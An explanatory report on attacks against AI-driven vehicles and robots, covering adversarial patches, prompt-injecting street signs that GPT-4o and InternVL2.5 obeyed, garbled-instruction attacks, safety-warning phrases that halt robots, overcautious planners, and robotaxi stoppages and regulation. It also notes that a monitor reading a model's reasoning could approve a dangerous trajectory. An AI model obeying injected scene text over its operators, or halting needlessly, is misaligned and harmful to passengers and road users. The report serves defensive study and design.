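A fallback for late answers does not protect against a wrong answer that arrives on time. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested patch attacks on three driving models in the CARLA simulator in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. In one scene, the car approached a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walked across, and a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it recommend a right turn into a concrete barrier at 85 km/h.

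The attack was black-box. The software made a small random change to the patch, then the opposite change, and checked which one brought the model's answer closer in meaning to a target sentence. It combined many of these comparisons to decide how to adjust the patch. The researchers estimate 6,000 queries per patch, but they also describe trying each candidate under five random variations, which could raise the total to 30,000.

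| Model | Unsafe advice at the crossing | Unsafe advice on the motorway | Unsafe advice without a patch | Pedestrian mentioned, normal → attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dolphins | 73% | 79% | 4% | 92% → 21% |
| OmniDrive | 72% | 76% | 5% | 90% → 35% |
| LeapVAD | 68% | 82% | 6% | 95% → 48% |

The percentages refer to frames taken half a second apart. The bad advice lasted six to eight frames in a row on average, or at least three seconds, so a rule that waits for three to five matching answers would not have stopped it.

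LeapVAD's fast and slow processes did not protect it, probably because both depend on the same vision-language model's description of the scene. It mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames and gave unsafe advice in 68%, so in at least 16% of frames it gave unsafe advice despite mentioning the pedestrian.

These success rates are for advice, and the researchers report no crashes. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured driving itself, including route completion and infractions, in closed-loop simulation with SimLingo. But its attack relies on image changes too faint to notice, which an attacker would have to insert between the camera and the model.

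### Garbled instructions

Alpamayo also takes a short text instruction, which in a real car might come from speech recognition. Teymoorianfard and colleagues changed the instruction's capital letters, scrambled words and added spelling errors, but kept its meaning. In closed-loop simulations of 50 recorded scenes, they applied one random corruption each time the model ran, without searching for an effective one. The car's deviation from its path, minus its error with clean text, exceeded a set threshold in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5.

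Straying does not necessarily lead to a crash. The corrupted text added about three or four collisions to Alpamayo 1's runs. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, so the effect on its safety is harder to judge. Because the corruptions were random, a bad microphone might cause the same problems without an attacker. Surprisingly, both models mostly ignored clearly written malicious instructions.

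With up to 100 attempts per scene, the same method at least doubled the number of reasoning tokens in 25% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 10% for Alpamayo 1.5.

Changes in the written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the trajectory, so a monitor that checks the reasoning for signs of trouble could approve a dangerous trajectory.

Cleaning the text cut the attack success rate against the reasoning from 84% to 43% and added almost no delay. The researchers converted the text to lower case, removed stray symbols and matched misspelt words to a small vocabulary. They did not test an attack adapted to this cleaning. A car that accepts only a fixed list of commands would be even less vulnerable to garbled text, but passengers could no longer phrase requests freely.

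### Signs that the model obeys

An attacker outside the car can also give the model instructions by placing text, such as a sign, in the camera's view. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an instruction arrives through material the model processes instead of from its user. Unlike an adversarial patch, the text is readable to people.

Burbano and colleagues optimised the wording and colours of such signs, added them to real street photographs, and gave the pictures to two general models in a DriveLM-style system. On the images used for the optimisation, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of cases and the open model InternVL2.5 in 54.7%. On new images, the rates were 81.9% and 51.3%. But when the new images had no sign, InternVL2.5 still chose that action in 33% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-4o, so much of its apparent vulnerability to the signs was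 ordinary error.

They also printed the signs and tested them with a small robot car that faced another robot. The models based their decisions on photographs from the robot's camera.

| Model | Drives on, no sign | Sign on the other robot | Sign beside the route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision but still cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The attack also worked with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a filter for English commands would miss some signs.

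*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-6 Astra, as robot controllers. Indirect injection succeeded in 82 to 91% of cases across five combinations of model and reasoning effort. For Astra, the overall attack success rate rose from 72% at the lowest reasoning effort to 94% at the highest. The robots were not cars, but the results give little sign that better models will learn to ignore injected text on their own.

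### Robots that freeze or halt

Two robot studies suggest how an attacker might make a language model stop acting. One of them, *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), attacked three models that control robot arms in simulation. It changed each pixel value in the input image by at most 4 of 255 levels so that the model would output a token that ends the action or means "do nothing". Because the attacker knows the model but not the user's instruction, the software alternated between rephrasing sample instructions to make freezing less likely and adjusting the image until the model froze anyway.

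The attack succeeded in 76.2% of cases on average, ranging from 59.8% for the model π0 to 95.4% for OpenVLA. Random noise of the same strength succeeded in at most 8% of cases on average.

When an attack freezes a robot arm, the arm's camera stays still, so the altered image continues to fit the scene. A car travelling at 50 km/h has a new view in every frame. It also keeps moving when its model stops producing actions, so another part of the system has to bring it to a controlled stop. A watchdog timer can at least detect the missing trajectory easily.

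Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, attacked a simulated home robot by inserting short, ordinary phrases that sounded like safety warnings into its audio transcript. The highest halt rate was 98.3%, for Gemini 3 Flash after three different warnings. With a single warning, the four models halted in 38 to 74% of cases, and these figures cover only the six most effective phrases. Using different phrases reliably raised the halt rate, but repeating one did not, perhaps because the models treated different phrases as independent evidence of danger.

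Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced the average halt rate for the five strongest phrases from 68% to 12%. But all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One of them, Qwen3-VL, mostly stopped halting but kept pausing to acknowledge the warnings, which disrupted its work in 98% of cases.

A home robot is designed to take spoken orders and can usually stop where it is. A car doesn't need to pass street sounds to its driving model as text, and if it doesn't, this attack can't reach the model. A siren detector can report a siren without passing on speech. An attacker may not need the car to use a language model, since ordinary driving rules can also make a cautious car stop.

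### Separating scene text from commands

A car must obey some of the text it sees, so a driving system can't accept orders only from the passenger or operator and treat all words in the scene as information. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) presents a defence that judges whether text is relevant before the model acts on it. In one example, an unprotected model followed a direction on an advertisement, while the protected one drove on as instructed. In another, the unprotected model ignored a genuine road-closure sign and the protected one stopped. These examples show that the defence can work, but two cases are too few to establish how often it fails.

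Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication can solve the problem on public roads. A household robot can learn whose orders to accept, but a car may have to follow instructions from a worker it has never encountered. The language model was attractive because it could read text in the scene, and removing all text from the images would take away that ability.

A designer could let unverified text make the car more cautious but never less. A false sign could then stop the car, but could not make it drive through a crossing with people on it. The designer could also require the map or a remote operator to confirm any text that would change the route. This would delay the car at real diversions, where the map is often out of date.

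### Checking the action independently

Steinberg and Gal recommend safeguards outside the language model, such as hardware interlocks or a separate safety classifier, but did not test any. In a car, an independent safety controller could compare each proposed trajectory with obstacles measured by LiDAR and radar, and brake if the two conflicted. Such a controller would probably have rejected the turn in the motorway scene, because a printed billboard does not remove a concrete barrier from LiDAR data.

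The controller needs its own perception. If it relied on the language model's description of the scene, it would make the same error, as LeapVAD's two processes seem to have done. A separate camera detector would be better, because the attacker's patch would have to fool it too. A different type of sensor would be better still.

Such a controller can check for collisions much more easily than for bad decisions. It would probably accept a turn into an empty street that is closed to traffic, or a detour to a place the attacker has chosen. It can also brake for a false obstacle that the language model had correctly ignored. None of these driving studies tested such a controller, so there are no figures yet for how many attacks it would stop or how often it would interrupt a normal journey.

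## Making a cautious vehicle stop

A safety controller that brakes under uncertainty protects against many wrong decisions, but an attacker can exploit this behavior. Faked objects can make a car brake, and false warnings can halt a robot controlled by a language model. Sometimes the attacker can succeed without faking anything, because the vehicle's own safety rules make it brake, wait or give up its route even though it detects every object correctly. Every processing stage also finishes on time, so a watchdog timer raises no alarm.

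### From uncertainty to a standstill

A planner usually has to obey fixed rules, such as a minimum distance from other objects and a list of road users it must let pass. If no trajectory satisfies them all, the car slows down and stops. Often the way clears on its own, for example when a pedestrian finishes crossing. If it doesn't, or if the software has low confidence in what to do next, a robotaxi can request help from remote staff.

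Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's staff do not watch the vehicles continuously. They answer specific requests, and the driving system can accept or reject their advice. If a vehicle cannot reach anyone in time, it may seek a minimal risk condition. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that several companies described this fallback to the senator's investigators and said the vehicle typically pulls off to the side of the road.

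### Searching for needless caution

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched for planning rules that stop a car without good reason. Their tool, PlanFuzz, tests the planning software of Apollo and Autoware automatically. To do this, it needs a definition of excessive caution, since stopping for a box in the middle of the lane is correct. The researchers therefore wrote rules of the form

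if every object meets the conditions, the planner must not stop

For a car following its lane, the conditions are that stationary objects and pedestrians are off the road, and that other vehicles are either behind the car or in lanes it does not need. If the planner stops anyway, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. The search works as follows:

1. PlanFuzz takes one moment from a simulated drive and adds random objects, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles.
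2. It moves any object that violates the conditions to the nearest position that satisfies them.
3. It runs the planner and measures how close the software came to a forbidden decision.
4. It keeps the scenes that came closest, changes them slightly and repeats the process.

The measurement in step 3 uses comparisons inside the planner's code. Suppose the planner stops if the lane's free width is less than the car's width of 2.1 metres. A scene with 2.3 metres of free width is closer to causing a stop than one with 2.5 metres, even though the car drives on in both. PlanFuzz could not rank the two scenes if it measured only whether the car stopped.

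PlanFuzz gives the planner the exact position and size of every object, which rules out detection errors as the cause of a stop. It found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Situation | Software | What triggers the flaw | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
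| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A vehicle following behind | Car never changes lanes |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | Another vehicle or object in front of the stopped one | Permanent stop |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
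| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Crossing at a stop sign | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |

The first flaw is a safety margin too wide for narrow lanes. Apollo added 0.4 metres to each roadside object. In a 2.7-metre urban lane, objects just outside both edges leave 1.9 metres (2.7 − 2 × 0.4). Apollo's default car width is 2.11 metres, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car then stops permanently. Autoware's margin was 1.2 metres, which causes the same problem on wider roads.

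At a stop sign, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that reached the junction first and waits for them to leave. The flaw was in its test for which ones were waiting, which was so broad that it included bicycles parked beside the road. Apollo would keep waiting because those bicycles never leave.

PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find a flaw. It took about 4.5 times as long without the measurement in step 3 and 3.6 times as long without the correction in step 2. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours. These times are for starting scenes in which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw, so a search from scratch would take longer.

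The researchers then tested three of the flaws in simulation with the complete driving software. In one test, Autoware stopped for two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane and had not moved after about 30 minutes. The researchers confirmed from the code that it never would. They also drove a real car by hand past a box and a rubbish bin in a car park and replayed the LiDAR recording through Autoware. The planner planned a stop in every frame. This shows that the flaw occurs with real sensor data, although Autoware was not driving the car.

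The tests covered Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and an older branch of Autoware. The researchers did not run PlanFuzz on Apollo 6.0, the latest version at the time, but confirmed that it still contained the flaws found in 5.0. The results do not show how commercial planners behave, but Wan and colleagues cite a passenger's video in which cones delayed a Waymo for more than ten minutes, although they were not blocking its way. The car called remote staff twice, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually came. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner was at fault, but Waymo had not published a cause.

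Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error, which a patch could fix. The other eight came from overcautious margins or rules, and relaxing those could cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting margins to the car's speed. If Apollo halved its margin at walking pace, for example, the narrow lane would have 2.3 metres of free width and the car could creep through. They did not test this. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, but two boxes left by an attacker may look the same as two left for rubbish collection.

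### Cones and mass orders

In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis in San Francisco. Fortune (2023) reports that this "Week of Cone" came just before a state hearing on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services. A Mission Local reporter watched the group stop one car from each company within 45 minutes. In the group's experience, company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

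Neither company answered questions about why a cone disabled its cars, according to LAist. A planning rule may have forbidden driving with an object on the bonnet, or the cone may have blocked a sensor. The protest was denial of service, but it may not have exploited the kind of weakness that PlanFuzz finds. In either case, protesters could disable a car in a few seconds with a common object, and the company then had to send a crew.

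Two years later, in July 2025, 50 people went to what organiser Riley Walz called San Francisco's longest dead-end street and all ordered a Waymo at once (Bedigan, 2025). Walz called it a "WAYMO DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attacks in which many computers flood a server. According to Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos* (2026), the pile-up led the company to disable rides until the next morning.

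This did not require the cars' perception or planning to fail. A limit on orders per customer would not have helped, because each person needed to order only one car. Per-client budgets failed for the same reason in the GateDrain experiments when attackers split their requests among many identities. A limit on how many cars can head to one street would work better, though it would also delay people leaving a concert.

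### The San Francisco power cut

The largest well-documented case of overcautious robotaxis happened without an attack. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

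Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California regulator. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests began to rise far above normal. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

The filing lists 829 vehicles that operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about two per vehicle. The city's transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis, which is the number of stops rather than vehicles. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it in just over 60 cases. Waymo says the total includes stops away from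 dark signals, some in ordinary traffic.

The consequences were still serious. According to SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The overload had also spread from the cars' requests to the company's hotline for first responders, which the city needed to get the cars moved. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher waited on hold on that line for 53 minutes.

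To get the same effect, an attacker would have to make hundreds of cars uncertain at once, which is much harder than stopping one with a cone. A power cut does this because it affects every junction in an area. The cars also run the same software, so they tend to respond to the same problem in the same way.

### Fleet stoppages in 2026

A fleet's connection to its cloud platform can also be a single point of failure. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网科技. The article attributes the stoppage to a loss of communication with the platform, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were.

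Several other vehicles ran into the stationary robotaxis from behind. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the phone on the rear screen brought effective help. According to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, 100 or more cars were affected and police reported no injuries. Baidu's service in the city was still suspended in July.

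These accounts contain no evidence of an attack. But if losing the cloud connection is enough to stop every car, an attacker could target the connection or the platform instead of the driving models. A car's own sensors still work without a connection, so a different design could have let the cars drive on to a safer place.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic. This was also an accident, and the cars' caution may have had little to do with it. But it shows that a long enough delay can drain a waiting car's battery and leave it needing a tow.

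### How requests overwhelm remote staff

Suppose c people answer requests and each request takes h minutes. Together they can complete c/h requests per minute. If λ requests arrive per minute and λ is greater than c/h, the backlog after t minutes is

backlog = (λ − c/h) · t

and a new request has to wait for roughly the backlog divided by c/h.

For example, ten staff who need one minute per request can complete ten requests per minute. On a normal day, six requests arrive per minute and most cars get an answer quickly. If a power cut raises this to 15, the backlog grows by five per minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes about ten minutes to reach a person. Even if the power then returns and requests fall to six per minute, the staff need another 25 minutes to clear the backlog.

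A brief attack does less damage. If an attacker made 50 cars each send one extra request over five minutes, 16 requests would arrive per minute and the backlog would reach 30. The last car would wait three minutes, and the backlog would clear less than eight minutes later. To keep the staff overloaded, the attacker would have to keep causing new requests.

A stopped car can block others, which then send requests of their own, so the attacker needs to trigger fewer. The legal scholar Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut. If each request leads, on average, to half a request from a car stuck behind, the normal six requests per minute become 6 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 12, already more than the ten people can handle. The number of cars in the area eventually limits the growth, since a car that is already waiting does not join the queue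 again.

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If 800 vehicles asked for help at once and each request took a minute, the last one would wait more than 11 minutes. The real wait could be much shorter or longer, because all seven companies in the Markey investigation refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. During the power cut, Waymo's vehicles did not all ask at the same moment, and the company told the San Francisco hearing that it can add staff when demand rises.

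Much of the Markey report is about connection delay, which ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds on average among the companies that gave a figure. This delay matters if a remote person has to react to moving traffic. But for a car waiting at a dark junction, the queue for remote help can add minutes, so a faster connection would make almost no difference.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith suspects that the industry has inadequate systems for sorting requests when there are too many. If ten cars are stuck behind one, answering the front car's request may free them all, while answering the others achieves nothing. Waymo has since told the city that it has created a triage system.

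Advice alone does not get every stopped car moving. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle remotely, so the group that can clear a blocked road this way is smaller than the total of 70.

### When stopping is the right choice

A planner has to weigh the cost of a collision against the cost of stopping for no reason. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, C the cost of driving on if it is, and S the cost of stopping if it isn't. Stopping is better if

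pC > (1 − p)S, which gives p > S / (C + S)

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. This is reasonable on a quiet street. On a fast road, a needless stop is worse because stopping suddenly may cause a crash. If a collision is only nine times as bad as the stop, the threshold rises to 10%.

With a low threshold, the car stops for more of the real pedestrians that it detects with low confidence, but an attacker needs to create very little doubt to stop it. The attacker can also make the car's estimate of p wrong. Suppose 2% of the people who stand at a certain spot beside a crossing step into the road. With a threshold of 1%, the car is right to wait. If an attacker pays someone to stand there all evening, the true probability is zero, but the car cannot tell this from the scene.

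The formula uses a fixed value for the harm of stopping, but that harm grows with the length of the stop and the number of cars affected. One robotaxi stopped for ten seconds is a minor nuisance, but a hundred stopped for an hour can block ambulances. A company that tests one car at a time could easily set the threshold too low for a fleet.

### Slowing down and pulling over

A car in doubt can slow down instead of stopping or driving on as normal. Slowing down is less disruptive than a full stop, so the car can do it on weaker evidence, and it gains time to collect more. If the doubt remains, the car can continue at low speed to a place where it can pull over. It would stop in the lane only if it could no longer drive safely even a short distance.

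Pulling over and parking does not prevent denial of service, since an attacker can still keep passengers from reaching their destination, but it does keep the attack from blocking other traffic. After Waymo suspended service during the power cut, it directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to the depots in waves.

Pulling over has its own risks. The car may have to cross another lane or a cycle path, and an elevated road may have no shoulder. If an attack has corrupted the car's perception, a short stop in the lane may be safer than a manoeuvre based on false data. The best fallback therefore depends on what has failed, since a car that has lost only its connection can do much more than one that has lost its cameras.

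Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. He argues that a robotaxi's system might belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if the vehicle simply pauses in a live lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not.

### Deciding without remote approval

The most direct way to prevent a backlog is to send fewer requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and has since adapted them to its larger fleet. It can now mark a region as being without power, so the cars have enough context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond earlier.

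In the queue example, suppose the power cut affects 30 junctions and staff review each one every ten minutes, with every car using the latest answer. The power cut then adds three requests per minute instead of nine. With the normal six, that makes nine per minute, just within the staff's capacity. A shared answer can also spread a mistake, so each car would still have to check for traffic and pedestrians itself. An attacker who falsely reports a power cut should not be able to make cars ignore a working red light.

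According to the article on the Wuhan stoppage, a draft mandatory national standard in China, completed in June 2026, would require an automated driving system to rely on its local software when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

With fewer checks, staff have fewer chances to catch an error, but their approval is not always reliable. The Markey report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. An overloaded worker might make such mistakes more often. A confirmation check is therefore worth keeping only where people clearly judge the situation better than the software does and the car can wait somewhere safe for an answer.

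### Keeping staff in reserve

Spare staff provide protection when cars do need help, but they are expensive. To handle 15 requests per minute with staff busy no more than 80% of the time, the company in the queue example would need 19 people instead of 10. On a normal day, with six requests per minute, those 19 people would be busy less than a third of the time. On-call staff cost less, but the backlog keeps growing until they arrive.

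A company can also limit how many cars it sends into an area when the queue starts to grow. Waymo's service ran for about 55 minutes after requests began to surge. An automatic rule could have stopped new trips into the area sooner and let cars with passengers finish theirs. But the rule must not be too easy to trigger, or a few dozen false requests could shut down service in a whole district.

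## What manufacturers must do, and what attacks have been reported

UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, dates from 2020. Two years later, *Phantom Sponges* showed that an altered image could slow an object detector. The regulation covers such latency attacks only through general wording. Carmakers also use engineering standards, but each standard deals with a different cause of danger, and a latency attack may not be clearly covered by any of them.

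### UN Regulation 155 and its threat list

Regulation 155 is law in the countries that apply it, and an authority there must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security vendor VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, which is the set of processes for finding, testing and monitoring risks. The system must cover a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval, for which the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle in proportion to the risks, and test the protection.

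An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. None of them describes an input designed to fool or slow a trained model. The closest entries are these:

| Entry | Threat | Closest attack on the processing chain | Measure the annex assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Large amounts of garbage data sent to the vehicle | Message flood | Detect the attack and recover from it |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Jamming or spoofing a sensor | Security controls on systems with remote access |
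| 24.1 | Denial of service, for example by flooding a CAN bus | CAN flood | Detect the attack and recover from it |
| 32.1 | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet | Tape over a LiDAR | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

The measures are poorly suited to some of these attacks. Access controls do nothing against a lamp pointed at a camera, and the measure on recovery sets no time limit, although a car that recovers after five seconds may already have crashed. Comparing data from different sources, which the annex suggests in another entry to counter manipulated sensor data, is more useful here.

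However, the list is only a minimum. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another measure if the listed one is not enough. A carmaker therefore cannot ignore latency attacks just because the annex doesn't name them, though an authority that only works through the list might overlook them.

### Four voluntary standards

Regulation 155 mentions the ISO standards only in a footnote, as examples of what an authority's staff should know. The standards are voluntary, but carmakers often require them in supplier contracts.

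ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) is a cybersecurity engineering standard that, according to VicOne, companies widely use to comply with Regulation 155. It sets out how to identify what an attacker could damage, rate the risk and decide what to do about it.

ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation. A typical example is a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

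ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends these two safety standards to AI in road vehicles and covers errors that come from training data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less agreement than a full ISO standard and is published faster.

### Rules for automated driving in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. The forum approved two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Countries can object to it until the end of January 2027, according to the United Nations notice of 30 July, and a country that doesn't object can still choose not to apply it from the start.

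The other text is a technical regulation for countries including the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that each country must put the regulation through its own rulemaking and may decline to adopt it.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

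The EU's AI Act describes the problem more directly than any of these vehicle rules. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist, where appropriate, inputs designed to make a model err, and uses the term "model evasion", though its list of attacks doesn't mention latency. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in a car, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use to the approval authority.

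The United States has no federal equivalent of Regulation 155. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. A security weakness can still lead to a recall. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet.

*Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles in June. It also reports that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill directing NHTSA to write safety rules for these vehicles, was pending in Congress. Also in June, NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would have to stop within the same distance as others, but NHTSA treats whether they brake at the right moment as a separate question. Attacks that hide a pedestrian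 or delay the detector affect whether a vehicle brakes in time.

NHTSA plans to use tests of "behavioral competencies", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency's head wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. Such standards suit ordinary driving better than attacks, because an attacker can look for whatever the published tests leave out.

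Congress has paid more attention to who makes the technology. Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the bill in July. In the House, a bill against connected-car products with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea was still awaiting review on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). It would cover whole vehicles and their software and communication hardware. Such a law might keep out a tampered component, but it would not make an approved supplier's detector harder to fool.

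China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to existing types from January 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also sets specific technical requirements and test methods. For example, a vehicle must recognise and handle denial-of-service attacks on its communication channels, though a pattern seen by a camera doesn't use those channels.

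### Rating the risk of a roadside pattern

A manufacturer could use ISO/SAE 21434 to assess a roadside pattern that floods the detector with false boxes. The asset would be timely perception output, and the damage would be the car braking too late for a stopped vehicle. The attack path would run from the scene through the camera and detector to non-maximum suppression (NMS) and the tracker.

The standard's annexes include an example method for scoring how much an attack demands of the attacker. A higher total means a less feasible attack. A total of up to 13 points is rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scores below are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

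| Factor | Car with a public detector | Car with a secret detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preparation time (up to a month) | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise (expert) | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system (public or confidential) | 0 | 7 |
| Opportunity (moderate) | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment (specialised) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 25 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low |

If the possible harm is severe, the standard's example matrix gives a risk of 4 out of 5 for the public detector and 2 for the secret one, a difference due entirely to secrecy. The lower rating is defensible because flooding patterns have mostly failed to transfer between detectors. But if someone extracts the model from a car they have bought and publishes it, the rating rises to 4. Regulation 155 lists the extraction of software from vehicles as product piracy, but a manufacturer that relies on secrecy should treat it as a safety risk too.

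To rate the harm, the analyst has to measure how long the whole processing chain takes on the production computer and how much extra delay it can tolerate. If the largest possible flood delays braking by 10 ms, the safety impact is probably negligible and the risk is 1, however easy the attack is. But in the simulated junction used to study DetStorm, a delay of 270 ms made the camera-based perception miss the obstacle.

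The manufacturer can then avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Capping the number of candidate detections that enter non-maximum suppression (NMS) would reduce it. The analyst should then assess adaptive attacks on the cap.

### How the hazard can fall between teams

In a large company, different teams usually apply these standards, and each could reasonably leave the pattern to another. The security team may look for forged messages or malicious code in radios, ports and networks, but a printed or projected pattern involves neither. The ISO 26262 team looks for faults, and here every component is working as designed. The ISO 21448 team may well study crowded crossings, which also produce many boxes, but its standard excludes deliberate attacks. The AI team may test the detector's accuracy and never measure its running time on hostile images.

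ISO 26262 requires effective communication between the safety and cybersecurity teams, but this helps only if someone raises the subject. It is more reliable to start from the effect, late perception, and make one person responsible for all its causes. These causes include a crowd, a software lock like the one in the WeRide car, a hostile program and a roadside pattern. A size limit or a fallback controller protects against several of them, so the manufacturer doesn't always have to decide which standard covers a cause.

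### What a regulator could ask to see

Under Regulation 155, an authority must refuse approval if it doesn't have enough information to assess the vehicle's security. The authority can inspect material that the manufacturer prefers to keep on its own premises, and must keep trade secrets confidential. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has published its procedure, with separate report templates for auditing the management system and for assessing and testing the vehicle type.

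The regulation prescribes no test for latency attacks, but an authority could reasonably request:

- the risk assessment entry for late perception, with the reasons for its scores
- the largest number of boxes and tracks each stage can receive, and the measured running time at that number on the production computer, with its other software running
- closed-loop tests that show what the car does when perception is late or missing
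- results from testers who knew the defences and tried to get around them
- the same results for the current version of the model

The authority must also test a vehicle, either itself or together with the manufacturer. It tests by sampling, focusing on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high, so a pattern with a risk of 2 out of 5 would probably not be in the sample. A rating that is too low can therefore prevent the test that would have revealed the error.

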